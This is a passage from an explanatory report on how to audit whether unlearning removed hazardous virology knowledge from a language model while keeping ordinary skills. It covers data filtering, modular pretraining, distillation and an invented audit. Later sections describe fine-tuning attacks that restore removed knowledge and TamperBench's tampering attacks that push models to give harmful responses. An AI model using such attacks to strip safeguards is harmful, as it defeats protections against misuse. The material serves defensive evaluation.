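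A developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons has a different problem, which is to limit what someone can get the finished model to do. Proof that the training data excluded a list of virology papers would offer little assurance if the model had learned the same facts from textbooks or could work them out. Thudi's argument is no obstacle here, because two models with identical weights have identical abilities, whatever data produced them. The developer has to test the model itself, and such tests give only lower bounds on what it can do.

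*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures the information about the forgotten data that an unlearned model still shares with the original. This helps in judging what an attacker might recover, but it can't show whether the company stopped using the newspaper's article. A model retrained without the article could share some of that information too, having learned it elsewhere.

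## How would one verify that an edit was both narrow and complete?

A newspaper that wants its article deleted from a model and a developer who wants to remove bioweapons knowledge need different proof, so an audit has to start by stating exactly what the edit was meant to do. Most papers call both aims unlearning, but *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives each its own reference model. If developers want to undo the effect of a forget set S on a model trained on data D, the edited model should match one trained on D without S. If they want to remove a concept, S contains only some examples of it, and the edited model should match one trained without any example of that concept.

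They illustrate the difference with a model that recognizes shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the rest of the data contains many circles but few stars. A model trained without the forget set would still recognize the two circles, because it could learn from the other circles, but it would miss the star. An edit meant to undo the effect of the forget set should therefore leave the model able to recognize circles, while an edit meant to remove the concept of a circle should not.

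The two aims also need different tests. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given text was in its training data. It suits the newspaper's request but not removing bioweapons knowledge, because it would miss what the model learned from other texts. Ataee and Triantafillou (a different Triantafillou) sort the common benchmarks by these two aims. WMDP is about removing a concept, TOFU and the news part of MUSE are mostly about removing data, and the Harry Potter books fall somewhere in between.

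Some concepts have no clear reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from almost any photograph, so nobody could say which photographs to leave out. Concepts also need boundaries. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) defines a concept as a person, event or other entity together with the facts directly linked to it. The edited model must not output those facts unless the prompt already contains them. The paper concedes that nobody can check this for every possible prompt.

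### Deleted facts that follow from other facts

A model may lose a fact but keep others that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can work out the unlearned fact.

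To block this deduction, the model has to lose the target fact and at least one of the other two. Wu and colleagues call a set of deletions minimal if it blocks every route to the target and would stop doing so if any of its facts were put back. There may be several such sets, so they use the one that the unlearning method came closest to removing:

recall = (facts in the set that the model lost) / (facts in the set)

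accuracy = (facts outside the set that the model kept) / (facts outside the set)

If the model knew only these three facts and lost only the target, recall would be 1/2.

The team invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They taught the facts to four models, then used four methods to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. No method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, with an average recall of 0.75 when accuracy was held at 0.8 or more.

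Even 0.8 is a lenient threshold, because any recall below 1 leaves a way to deduce the target. But the models had learned these facts by fine-tuning, and the team asked about each fact separately without testing whether the models could make the deductions. Virology also has no list of rules like the study's 48. An auditor can instead take a model that was trained on ordinary virology but never on the target, and ask it questions that require combining facts. If it can answer them, the developer has to remove more ordinary virology or make a weaker claim about what the edit removed.

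### The models to compare with

The original model is the reference for narrowness. The auditor should also run it twice, to see how many answers flip without any edit.

An auditor can use a sham edit as a control to help explain any damage. This means applying the same unlearning method to a neutral subject, such as medieval farming, until the weights have moved as far as they did in the real edit. Suppose accuracy on ordinary virology falls by 6 points after the real edit. If it falls by 1 point after the sham, most of the damage probably comes from how close ordinary virology is to the dangerous virology being removed. If it falls by 5, the method is too destructive. The real edit isn't narrow in either case, but the developer would need to fix a different problem. If the sham also lowers the score on dangerous virology, part of the drop in that score after the real edit is general damage.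 Edits of the same size can disturb a model differently, so several shams on different subjects are better than one.

The best way to check that an edit is complete is to compare the edited model with one that never learned the subject. If the edit is meant to remove a concept, building that second model requires finding and removing all the relevant text in the training data, then training again. Few developers would do this just to check an edit, but researchers have done it with smaller models.

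### What a model looks like when it never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dangerous biology and some without it. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. In the last stage of training, their weak filter passed such documents to a small classifier, which allowed many of them into the training data.

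WMDP's biology questions are partly guessable, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each one.

| Training data | WMDP biology, harder to guess | WMDP biology, options apart | MMLU |
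|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter in last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models still scored 34% to 35% on the first test, well above the 25% expected from guessing. An auditor who required a score of 25% could therefore fail a model that had never seen the flagged documents.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers from WMDP's forget set. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid representation rerouting in an unfiltered model.

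Filtering doesn't stop a model from using what it reads in the prompt. When each question included a paper's abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract. A developer who claims that an edit is complete should therefore say whether the claim covers users who paste in a paper.

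These models were also weak, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half of the standard WMDP biology questions right. The blocklist removed so much text that a filtered model may be worse at ordinary virology than the original, which makes it a poor reference for judging whether an edit was narrow, though still a good one for judging whether it was complete.

Later methods filter more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine and tried to keep biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered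 model scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Other researchers keep the unwanted text in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to weights they can delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this for biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted those weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

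Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language into separate modules. Switching a module off gave results close to those of a model trained without that subject, in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. This took one training run, where filtering would have needed five. The modules also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The filtered model predicted the unwanted text as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the model with its modules switched off.

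These results come from fairly small models, and both Shilov's and Roland's teams mostly measured how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

A developer with a finished model can use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a small model trained on English and Korean and a clean model trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the clean one on text in both languages until their outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the clean model did. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the clean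 one learned Korean about as slowly as the clean one did.

This is an experimental counterpart to Bakman's theorem that models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. Developers can also use it to make unlearning last, by removing a subject from a model with an ordinary unlearning method and then training a new model to imitate the edited one.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly:

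θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. They then trained this damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. A higher α made relearning harder but required more training. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained without the unwanted data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing power.

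The method did less well on a real model. On Gemma-2-2B, it made the removed WMDP knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### An audit of an invented case

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of an 8-billion-parameter chat model. An edit should first remove the model's knowledge of how to make viruses spread more easily, but keep the rest of its virology, such as how vaccines work and how hospitals diagnose infections. Before making the edit, the developer and an auditor agree on these tests, in which "the filtered model" means one trained without material on making viruses spread more easily.

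| Claim | Test | Reference | Tolerance | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability is intact | 5,000 exam questions | Original | 90% interval within 2 points | The interval reaches a loss of 2.5 points |
| Individual answers are stable | Flips on the same questions | Original, run twice and at 8 bits | No more flips than rounding to 8 bits causes | The score is the same, but twice as many answers flip |
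| Ordinary virology is intact | 2,000 new questions, some with written answers | Original and shams | 90% interval within 3 points | Answers about vaccines get worse while the general score holds |
| There are no large holes | Automated search for harmless questions the model fails | Original and shams, with equal effort | No more failures than the worst sham | The model writes gibberish about handwashing |
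| Behaviour is the same | Refusals, flattery and harmful advice on other subjects | Original | 90% interval within 2 points | The model refuses any question about viruses |
| Prompts don't bring out the target | 3,000 sampled requests with written answers | Filtered model | No usable answers beyond what the filtered model can give | One usable answer |
| Kept facts don't reveal the target | Questions that combine several facts | Filtered model | Within 5 points | The model works out a removed method |
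| Training doesn't restore the target | Fine-tuning on some target facts and testing on others, for up to 10,000 steps; also rounding | Filtered model after the same attack | Within 5 points of its best score | The edited model reaches 60% and the filtered one 35% |

The margins determine how many questions the auditor needs. If the edit flips a fifth of the answers between right and wrong without changing the true accuracy, about 1,900 questions give an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin. MMLU has fewer than 200 virology questions, so with that many flips the 90% interval would extend at least 5 points either way, and someone has to write new questions. Probes and activation patching could add evidence about completeness, but they are too easy to fool to decide whether the edit passes.

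The figure of 3,000 requests comes from the rule of three. If a model gives a usable answer to a share p of requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 3,000 requests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This is Srivastava's calculation, rearranged. One failure raises the limit to about 0.16%. The test is also strict, because a model that fails on only 0.02% of requests still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

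The limit applies only to the kind of request the auditor sampled, so a test of direct questions in English doesn't cover role-play or questions in Korean. Thirty questions with 100 rewordings each don't count as 3,000 independent requests. If the grader misses one usable answer in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Even at 0.1%, if people sent 100,000 such requests a day, the model could give 100 usable answers. An attacker would also search for a prompt that works instead of sampling at random, which is one reason to include fine-tuning in the audit.

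### Reading the two results together

A model that nobody has edited passes every test of narrowness, and one with random weights passes every test of completeness. Suppose the developer in the invented case tries two strengths of edit and gets these results:

| Edit | Change on ordinary virology | Target score after fine-tuning | Filtered model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −7 points | 36% | 34% |
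| Mild | −1 point | 61% | 34% |

The strong edit isn't narrow and the mild one isn't complete, though each may meet the other requirement. If the developer reported the virology score from the mild edit and the fine-tuning result from the strong one, readers would think a single model had passed both tests. The auditor therefore has to run every test on the same saved weights, at the numerical precision people will use.

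Real edits show the same conflict. When Wu and colleagues pushed gradient ascent to a recall of at least 0.8 on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which were closer to the target. In the TRIAGE tests, even RMU, which had the best adjacency gap on Llama-3.1-8B, raised the model's perplexity on adjacent text about 100-fold.

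The auditor should also retest ordinary virology after the fine-tuning attack. If that score recovers while the score on the target stays low, the edit probably removed something specific rather than just damaging the model.

Some targets can't be separated from the knowledge around them. Roland and colleagues warn that when unwanted abilities overlap heavily with wanted ones, clean separation may be impossible with any method. In that case the developer can accept that the model will lose some ordinary virology, or leave the knowledge in and restrict who can use the model.

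### What it costs and who can do it

Anyone who can send prompts to both the original and the edited model can run most of the tests in the audit. Fine-tuning and rounding require the edited model's weights, although a company could let an auditor fine-tune a copy on its own servers. The sham edits require the original weights and the exact unlearning method. Only someone with the training data can make the filtered model.

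The fine-tuning attack is fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so trying 40 settings would take 1,360 chip-hours for each model. Testing the edited model, the filtered model and one sham would take 4,080 chip-hours, or about $12,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Good questions and training text may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests.

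Producing the filtered model takes the most computing. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing O'Brien and colleagues used for training, but the model then has to be trained from scratch. If the 8-billion-weight model had learned from 15 trillion tokens, training a filtered version would take about 32 times as much computing as training one of theirs. A developer could plan ahead by training the original with removable modules, as Roland and colleagues did.

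An auditor who can't afford to train a filtered model can still check a test by running the same attack on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues published. If the attack gives the same results on both, the auditor can't use it to judge whether an edit was complete.

### What developers report and what TamperBench requires

The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies. The tests therefore have to be done before release. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

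In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to test whether safeguards survive tampering. They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful responses without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74.

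The cap on lost ability matters because an attack can also make a model much less capable. Without the cap, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so it might be of little practical help to an attacker.

The search over settings matters because a weak attack makes a defence look strong. With a defence called Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 for harmfulness after a deliberately weakened attack, compared with 0.56 without the defence. After the full attack, every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82.

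TamperBench's published results show whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they have lost the knowledge needed to fulfil them. An auditor of the virology edit could use TamperBench's attacks, its search over settings and its cap on lost ability. The auditor would have to replace the harmfulness score with questions about the target and add a filtered model for comparison.
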